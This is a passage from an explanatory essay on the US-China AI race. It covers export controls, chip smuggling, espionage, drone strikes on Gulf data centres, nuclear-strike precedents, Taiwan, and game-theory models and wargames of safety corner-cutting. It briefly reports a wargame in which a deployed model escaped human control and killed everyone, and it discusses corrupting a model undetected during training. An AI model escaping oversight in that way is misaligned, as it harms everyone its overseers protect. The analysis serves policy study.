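Falling share prices would probably do more harm, because people who feel poorer spend less. After the internet bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value, and unemployment rose from about 4 percent to just over 6 percent. Unemployment reached 10 percent after the 2008 banking crisis. Rice warns of 25 percent unemployment, which the United States last had in the Great Depression, along with 10 percent inflation. He thinks wasted investment and a national debt of about $38 trillion would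 together cause this. The debt would limit what the government could spend on a rescue, but he doesn't show how a fall in AI investment would produce a depression.

The effect of an AI crash on the contest with China is harder to judge. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would gain in the long run. American companies would run short of money, lay off skilled people and raise their prices. Chinese developers have more varied sources of money, including the state, and have concentrated on cheaper models with practical uses. They could take over markets in developing countries, and each new system built on Chinese AI would make it more expensive to switch back.

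When Chatham House published this argument in December 2025, it gave a plateau in language models' abilities as one reason for a crash, but the models have kept improving since. Its other reason, that companies might not earn enough to justify their spending, can still be true of a technology that works very well, as it was of the railways.

There are also reasons to think that China would suffer from an American crash. According to Radio Free Asia, the US-China commission describes a Chinese economy with weak demand at home, a property slump and too many factories, and expects its goods trade surplus to exceed $1 trillion for the second year running. China depends so much on foreign buyers that it would be badly hurt if the crash spread abroad. The House committee believes that much of Chinese AI developers' apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. These developers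 would have less to copy if American laboratories stopped producing better models.

Chips would also become cheaper as data centres went out of business or cancelled orders. Chinese companies could benefit if they were allowed to buy the chips, but so could the surviving American companies or the US government.

Someone who thinks the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the world would therefore see a crash as a reason for the state to step in. Chatham House expects struggling American companies to seek more defence and security contracts, since government money would be more reliable than consumers'. The companies would then depend on the Pentagon to survive, and the American AI industry would be much closer to a wartime industry than it is now.

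## How far have states obstructed one another, and would they attack?

The US government may not be building superintelligence itself, but since 2022 it has openly tried to slow China's AI development. A state can obstruct a rival by refusing to sell to it, stealing from it, secretly damaging its projects or bombing them. There is plenty of evidence that states have used the milder methods, but very little that they have used the violent ones.

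### Trade

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Officials justified the rules mainly by citing military uses of AI. Paul Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, describes the goal more broadly as slowing Chinese companies' development of advanced models.

The rules score each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. At first, companies could still sell China a chip over the limit if it exchanged data with other chips slowly enough. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but has slower connections, and DeepSeek trained the model underlying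 R1 on about 2,000 of them. The United States removed that exception in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400.

The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented that summer. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same score as the H100 and more memory, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The next month the Commerce Department, which had been blocking such chips, began considering licences case by case.

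US export controls on chips have hurt China's AI developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while analysts thought Nvidia had sold China about a million H20 chips in 2024. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on large computing clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity and China had about 15 percent. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies spend much more.

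Smuggling has narrowed the gap. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000, not far below Huawei's expected output for 2025. Huawei also obtained many processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another Chinese company that ordered them under its own name.

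Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks closing the loopholes would extend the American lead to 18 months or more. According to Delfineo (2026), an investment newsletter that summarised his article in the Financial Times, he cites a case of smugglers diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through South-East Asia. He also wants to end H200 sales and stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud services. An 18-month lead would be more than twice the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. But this is an advocate's forecast, and stricter controls would also give China more reason to develop its own chips.

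China has answered with controls of its own. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and the following month Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for lack of magnets. In October China announced much wider rules, including case-by-case review of exports for advanced chipmaking and for AI with possible military uses. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

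This standoff is the closest thing on record to the deterrence that supporters of MAIM hope for. Each side could see how much damage the other could do, and both backed away from their newest measures without anyone dying. But the truce left the older chip controls in place and didn't stop either country from developing AI.

China has also turned away American chips. In 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia products. Early in 2026 customs officials held up the H200. These actions fit a government that wants a strong chip industry of its own within a decade better than one that expects the next year of AI research to decide everything.

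In June 2026 the United States went beyond restricting chips and suspended foreign access to some of Anthropic's models. This makes distillation harder, but it also shuts out customers who pose no threat. Washington still generally wants to trade with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times.

### Espionage and sabotage

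In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. The jurors concluded that he intended to benefit the Chinese government, but the verdict doesn't show that the government sent him.

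American spies have stolen technology secrets too. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the National Security Agency broke into Huawei's network and copied the source code of some of its products, years before Huawei became China's leading maker of AI chips.

OpenAI reported in 2024 that a group it suspected of working from China had also sent its employees malicious emails, without success. The Harrises' claim about Chinese spies in American laboratories goes well beyond these cases. It may be true, since successful spying can go undetected, but the public has no way to check it.

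A spy who can read a network can often damage it too. US agencies said in early 2024 that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of American power, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies thought the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. Data centres need electricity, so China may already have some ability to interrupt American AI training without hacking an AI company. It would be hard to do this without also cutting power to homes and hospitals, and Americans would probably treat that as an attack on the country.

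No government has publicly confirmed that it sabotaged a rival's AI training, or that a rival sabotaged its own. The best-known case of sabotage happened inside ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with its model training and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He seems to have acted alone.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Ten more might have gone unnoticed, but they also would have achieved little, since Meta kept the training running more than 90 percent of the time despite the failures. That supports Abecassis's doubts about cyberattacks on training. A more ambitious saboteur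 would try to corrupt the finished model without visibly disrupting its training.

Theory predicts more sabotage than the public record contains. In Root's model of the race, two countries that choose only once whether to sabotage each other both do it. Real governments may hold back because they will have to deal with each other again, or they may have hidden their sabotage.

Secrecy can be dangerous because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

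### The data centres in the Gulf

Drone attacks have now damaged data centres in a war. At the start of March 2026, just after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones "directly struck" two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to AFP's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026).

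The failure of these sites disrupted banks and other businesses across the region. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* also blamed it for closing the Emirati stock market for two days and stranding tens of thousands of airline passengers. That probably overstates the role of the data centres, since drones and missiles overhead are enough to close an airport.

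Amazon didn't say at first whose drones they were. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed another attack, this time with cruise missiles, on what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Their claim to have destroyed it is unconfirmed.

The sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The article's opening paragraphs, which BenLurkin (2026) reposted on an American discussion forum, mention continuing repairs with no completion date. Iranian state television, however, reported in Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) that Amazon could not restore them.

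There is no good evidence that Iran wanted to slow anyone's progress in AI. Press TV called the strikes retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. The reposted article says Iran aimed its drones at American data centres because they were valuable, which is an ordinary reason to attack an enemy's infrastructure in a war. Amazon's Gulf sites served banks, airports and other businesses, and American laboratories could train their models elsewhere. Iran was also far too weak in AI to be racing the United States.

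NDTV suggests a military motive as well, because armies now store data and plan operations on commercial computers. TechRadar reports that the strikes knocked some American military systems offline. If so, Iran attacked AI that the United States was already using, which is different from preventing the United States from building better AI.

Still, the attacks are some evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. The security chief told the Harrises that repairs would take at least six months, which now looks realistic. The damage may also discourage investors. According to the reposted article, OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi but still hadn't signed a lease. The article doesn't show that the drones were the reason.

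We can't tell from the strikes whether a country at peace would start a war over a data centre. Iran was already under attack, so it had much less to lose by hitting another target.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Evidence on whether states would attack has to come from an older technology, nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the state seeking the bomb was highly authoritarian, and when the two had conflicting foreign policies.

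Their estimate for past fighting is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past fighting clearly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Fox and colleagues got the same result in 2020 from the original data and code, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

In a later chapter, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on facilities in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. The table sorts his main examples by whether the target already had nuclear weapons.

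| Target | Attacked | Considered, but not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Had no nuclear arsenal yet | German-occupied Norway (1942–44), Iraq (1980, 1981, 1991, 1993, 1998), Iran (from 1984), Syria (2007) | Israel (1967), China (early 1960s), South Africa (1970s), Pakistan and India (1980s), North Korea (1990s) |
| Already had nuclear weapons | Israel (1991), by Iraqi missiles that missed | Soviet Union (1950s), China (1969), Israel (1981) |

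Israel and the United States added another case in June 2025, when they bombed Iran's uranium enrichment sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons.

The second row of the table matters most for AI, because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Iraq made the only attack in that row, when it was already at war with an American-led coalition. Fuhrmann thinks such attacks remain possible, since governments have considered them more than once. But in his account, no government has attacked a nuclear-armed state's programme in peacetime.

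The United States and China otherwise fit the pattern fairly well. They fought each other in Korea, China's government is authoritarian, and their interests conflict. It would be surprising if American officials never discussed attacking Chinese AI. The pattern gives less reason to expect a Chinese attack on the United States, since in Fuhrmann's account every strike on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy.

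Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in an earlier version of their study, concluded that neither fear of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. But their study covers targets without nuclear weapons, so attackers risked much milder retaliation than China or the United States could inflict. That limits the support the finding seems to give those who expect states to sabotage a superintelligence project whatever the consequences. A government that planned an attack but backed down out of fear also still counts as having considered one, which could hide some of the effect of fear.

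Individual cases suggest that leaders do weigh the consequences of attacking. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the operation would be easy. Israel then bombed the reactor itself.

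### What the attacks achieved

The Americans came closest to attacking a future superpower's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson studied the declassified record in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. American planners considered air strikes and Taiwanese saboteurs, and Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons.

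A 1964 State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, which could only have delayed the arsenal. Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in September not to strike without provocation, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. The deliberations did not delay China. If anything, the threat encouraged it to hurry, because Mao reportedly chose to test soon instead of waiting for safer sites in the interior.

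American officials changed their minds partly because they closely examined what the bomb would let China do. A government might likewise examine what AI would let a rival do and decide it could tolerate that, but it could hardly do so if it believed the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor from the air, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Historians still argue about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq never got plutonium from the reactor, but the reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb, and France and international inspectors were watching it.

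Saddam Hussein responded by starting a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, although others have questioned his reliability. According to Fuhrmann, American bombing missed some of the programme's sites in 1991 because the Americans didn't know the sites existed. An attack that slows a state's visible work can therefore speed up its secret work.

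The Stuxnet worm was the closest nuclear equivalent to sabotaging a training run. It made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 of them in 2009 and 2010. American officials privately claimed that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts have argued that the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the machines within months and its total production of enriched uranium kept rising. Iran also improved its cyber forces, and US officials later blamed Iran for attacks on American banks.

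Even the longest of these estimated delays would be modest in a nuclear programme that lasts for decades, but it could matter much more in AI. If two countries are seven months apart, a delay of 18 months would put the leader almost a year behind. However, an AI developer with a saved copy of its model may recover faster than Iran did. A cyberattack on a single training run seems more likely to cause a delay of a few weeks, which would leave most of the lead intact.

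### Taiwan

Fuhrmann notes that when Israel struck the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, each had one facility whose loss would stop most of the work. A nuclear programme with many sites is a much harder target, and the American and Chinese AI industries each have hundreds of sites. But nearly all the leading American AI chips depend on one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its own.

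China has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but doesn't say whether it would fight for the island. The dispute is decades older than the AI race, but export controls have changed what each side could lose in a war. They now bar the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so its destruction would directly hurt American AI more than Chinese AI.

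This might make an attack more tempting to China, but only if its leaders cared about little except AI. Chinese factories buy huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips, and a war could close China's export markets. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, with China among the countries worst hit.

China probably couldn't capture Taiwan's chip plants in working order. They need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and thousands of experienced engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC, which runs the plants, and ASML, which makes the Dutch machines, could disable the most advanced machines remotely. An invasion or blockade would therefore keep chips from the United States without giving China many of them.

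An attack on Taiwan would also work slowly, because existing data centres would keep running. Suppose the United States has five times as much computing power as China, and the loss of Taiwan stops it from adding any more. If Chinese capacity doubled every year, China would still need about 2.3 years to catch up. These figures are invented, and plants in Arizona and South Korea would reduce the loss. A leader who expected American superintelligence within six months would therefore gain little from attacking Taiwan, but one who expected it in five years could gain a good deal.

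An AI race could also make an existing crisis harder to interpret. If China blockaded Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, American officials who believed they were in such a race might see the blockade as an attempt to cripple their laboratories and respond more forcefully than they would have over Taiwan alone.

### When a government might attack over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four things that they think a government would consider:

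- how large and how fast it expects the change in the balance of power to be
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway

Burdette and Demelash think the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country's lead to last. Advocates of racing want leaders to hold these beliefs. Import AI concludes that explaining the power of advanced AI to policymakers could make an attack more likely, though keeping them ignorant is hardly a sensible alternative.

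Burdette and Demelash's most surprising finding is that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They worry more about the country that gets there first and sees its rival about to catch up, whereas MAIM mainly assumes that the country behind will threaten the one ahead.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose losing to the other side would do either country 100 units of harm, and launching an open attack would do it 30. The country behind thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival's AGI will prove decisive, and an attack has a 40 percent chance of preventing that. The expected benefit of attacking is 12, which is less than 30, so it doesn't attack. The country ahead has seen what its own AGI can do, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a second AGI would be disastrous for it. Its new weapons give an attack a 70 percent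 chance of success, so the expected benefit is 42, and it attacks.

The result changes if the leader can tolerate equality. Losing a monopoly usually means having an equal, which most governments would much prefer to having a master. If the leader puts that loss at 60 instead of 100, the benefit of attacking falls to about 25 and the leader does not attack. The United States accepted the end of its nuclear monopoly in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union, although some Americans wanted to.

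Uncertainty could push leaders to act before it is too late, or it could persuade them to wait until they know what AGI does. A RAND paper whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* considers both possibilities.

Americans have started to discuss these options publicly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on how AGI might change US-China competition, includes Jacob Stokes's list of ways to stop China from reaching AGI first. According to TechRadar, he thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded in *Military strikes on China's data centers* that talk of attacking civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also presented CNAS as close to the US government, partly because one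 of its founders later worked in the White House. A think tank's list is poor evidence of American plans, but Chinese planners may take it more seriously than Americans do.

Governments have slowed a rival's AI development and made it more expensive, but the record doesn't show that they have crippled it. Spies and smugglers have taken some of what the controls were meant to protect. There is no public evidence of the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on, and the nuclear cases give little reason to expect open attacks on a nuclear-armed country. The nuclear cases may be a poor guide, though, because no government has yet believed that a rival was a few months away from dominating it for good.

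## Does racing weaken safety precautions?

A race could end in disaster without any attack, because a developer that fears coming second may release a system it can't control. Rendall and colleagues warn that a contest between states could become a race to the bottom, in which developers take less care and governments regulate them less strictly.

Engineers who are racing a rival run fewer tests and have less time to understand the results. Their company may also be tempted to move chips and staff from safety research to making its models more capable. If it keeps its methods secret from rivals, fewer outsiders can notice its mistakes.

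Gan (2026) shows in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that time matters most if safety researchers keep learning. The paper models the period from when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, using a powerful AI system adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds more. Safety research reduces both dangers, and early lessons keep protecting later systems.

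At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when AI is improving fastest. A company that hurries reaches those months having learned little about safety. In the model, 15 months of safety research cut the danger at any given capability and pace to about 27 percent of what it would otherwise be, and 30 months cut it to about 8 percent.

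Going slowly isn't always safer, though. If researchers learned nothing useful in the extra months, a delay would only prolong people's exposure to the dangerous models already in use.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why competition could make developers careless even though they would also suffer from a disaster.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

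Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams face the same choice, so they settle on the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. One team now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

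- **The gain:** its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is *ε* × *se*/*μ*.
- **The cost:** if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. Setting the two equal gives

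*s* = *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1.

With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Three teams choose one-third, and the risk is 67 percent. If two teams dislike each other only half as much (*e* = 0.5), they choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, what matters is how far the leader is ahead of the second team. Call this distance *d*. The follower can overtake a leader with safety *s* by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. It would then receive almost *s* − *d*, whereas it receives *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses

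*s* = *d*/*e*, capped at 1.

When *μ* and *e* are 1, two capabilities picked at random differ by one-third on average. The leader's average safety is therefore one-third, and the average risk is 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks for other cases, all with *μ* equal to 1:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
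|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

The teams are safest when they know least about where they stand in the race. A team that knows nothing sets its precautions for an average race, but a leader that can see a rival close behind drops nearly all of its precautions. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.05, the risk is 95 percent.

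### Lead and enmity

The formula *s* = *d*/*e* gives some support to both sides of the argument about racing. In the model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, and hostility makes it less careful. Advocates of racing want a long lead so that they can use some of it for safety, while opponents fear that racing makes the powers more hostile.

For example, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 if enmity (*e*) is 0.5. A crash programme that doubled its lead would raise the safety level to 0.8, but if the programme also doubled enmity, the safety level would stay at 0.4.

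Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation, because the follower decides whether to keep cutting corners. If the United States is ahead, it can be more cautious when China's leaders don't dread an American victory. This is a good reason to promise a rival in advance that it will keep its independence, as Aschenbrenner proposes, and not to tell it that the purpose of the race is to dominate it.

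In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams know how to make AI completely safe and cause disasters only when they choose not to, so a team without competitors would never cause one. This leaves out a serious difficulty, since real developers might spend a long lead over their rivals on safety research and still fail.

The percentages also depend on *μ*. If *μ* is 2 instead of 1, skill matters more than cutting corners, and two teams that know nothing choose complete safety even when *e* is 1. The model is therefore useful for identifying what makes a race more dangerous, but not for estimating how dangerous the present one is.

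### When both sides share the disaster

Other researchers have extended this work to races between countries. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), two such studies examine how uncertainty, information and strategic competition can encourage risky deployment or too little spending on safety (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022; Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024).

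Information about rivals' capabilities may help more when developers can respond to each other over time. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward a rival for holding back and can use information about its capabilities only to judge how close the race is.

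The gloomiest of the later models comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. It concerns two states that are close to deploying AGI. Let *V* be the value of AGI to the winner, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the harm that a disaster would do to each state, and *I* the cost of deploying. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

| Choice | Expected payoff |
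|---|---|
| Deploy first | *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* |
| Let the rival deploy first | −(1 − *π*)*D* |

Both payoffs include the same expected loss from a disaster, so this loss cancels out when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, no matter how large the disaster would be.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *π* is 0.6, *D* is 200 and *I* is 10. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −30, while letting the rival go first has a payoff of −80. The state therefore deploys first, even though it expects deployment to do it more harm than good. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it covers any *V* between about 17 and 150. A worse disaster makes the region larger. If *D* doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to about 283.

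This result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway, with equally poor precautions. If the rival waited too, a state that waited would receive 0, which is better than −30. With the original numbers, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 63 percent likely to wait too. Tan defends the assumption by limiting the model to a race that is already under way. RAND's game gave a similar result once one country had started to rush.

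A state or company may also think that it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of building safe AI at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, letting the rival go first is another 20 units worse. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all used this reasoning. Someone who reasons this way has more reason to hurry the more they fear a disaster. But if both sides think they are the more careful one, at least one is wrong. By the same arithmetic, a developer that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to stay behind.

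Tan proposes making the winner share the prize, which would reduce the reward for being first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a similar idea to Armstrong's model. A company that expects a share of its rival's profits has less reason to mind losing, which lowers its enmity.

### Competition between companies

In Gan's model, three companies competing for commercial leadership get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe. If all three kept to the same limit on how much of their computing power they devote to making AI more capable, the period would last 69 months, but the chance of a catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

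The companies hurry because each wants to win customers from the others and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on its competitors. Gan can't give a single figure for how much each factor contributes, because the answer depends on which is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, competition for customers accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent.

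A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a limit on all companies would, because its competitors only partly match the slowdown. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, instead of 5 percent, would help, but not enough, because the risk in a race would still be about 54 percent.

These numbers warrant considerable caution. Gan took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. Gan also adjusted the strength of competition until the companies in the model chose to race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real companies make that choice.

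The common limit is also so strict that most people would probably call it a halt. Under Gan's formula, a 69-month period requires the companies to cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Progress continues only because their total computing power doubles every six months.

### How people behave in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people respond to this kind of pressure by having pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60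 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and a person's general willingness to take risks did not predict unsafe choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 people and found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds by about 80 percent, other things being equal. This fits the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors.

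The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Players who had just chosen safe development seemed more likely to switch to unsafe development when they were behind, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another when they were ahead.

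In this experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to the risk of a disaster that their rival might cause anyway.

### Simulation games

The game Intelligence Rising comes closer to the real situation. Players usually form four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a trade embargo or a cyberattack, and decides what AI research to pursue, without knowing what the other teams are about to do. A facilitator then determines the outcome, sometimes by rolling dice. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

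*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, on AI or its governance.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many players knew about the dangers and talked about them during the game. Teams playing companies often told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves, then tried to catch up at the end. Teams playing governments were more responsible, and those playing China took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States.

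Players sometimes paused before anyone had reached AGI, and these games often ended better. Holding back a finished system seems to have been much harder.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a game played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. When human-level AI came within reach, no team spent anything on safety research that turn. One team eventually deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and killed everyone.

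*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who expected an advantage from coming first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. A belief that speed is decisive may therefore weaken precautions in government as well as in laboratories.

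### What role-play can show

The 43 games are much weaker evidence than 43 separate experiments would be. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results. They found many players through people they knew and filled in a written record for only 17 games. They wanted the game to warn players about the dangers of AI and designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

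The end of a game also puts unusual pressure on players. A team that holds back its AI on the last turn never gets to use it, whereas a real company can run more tests and release its model a month later. This may partly explain why nobody delayed.

We therefore can't use how often the players destroy the world to estimate how likely that is in reality. But role-play can reveal how a plan might go wrong. Most of the players had thought more about AI risk than the average minister or company director has, so these games give some reason to doubt that understanding the danger is enough to make people careful.

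Governments have tried similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials began planning for AGI in 2022 and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. The results are secret, so they can't help settle the question in public.

### What companies did in 2026

The behaviour of real companies is better evidence, although there are only a few cases. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

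This is close to what Armstrong's formula predicts, since a developer with a small lead can't be very cautious without losing it. It supports the case for a long lead and the case against racing equally well. However, Anthropic changed a promise about its future conduct, which doesn't show that its everyday precautions became weaker.

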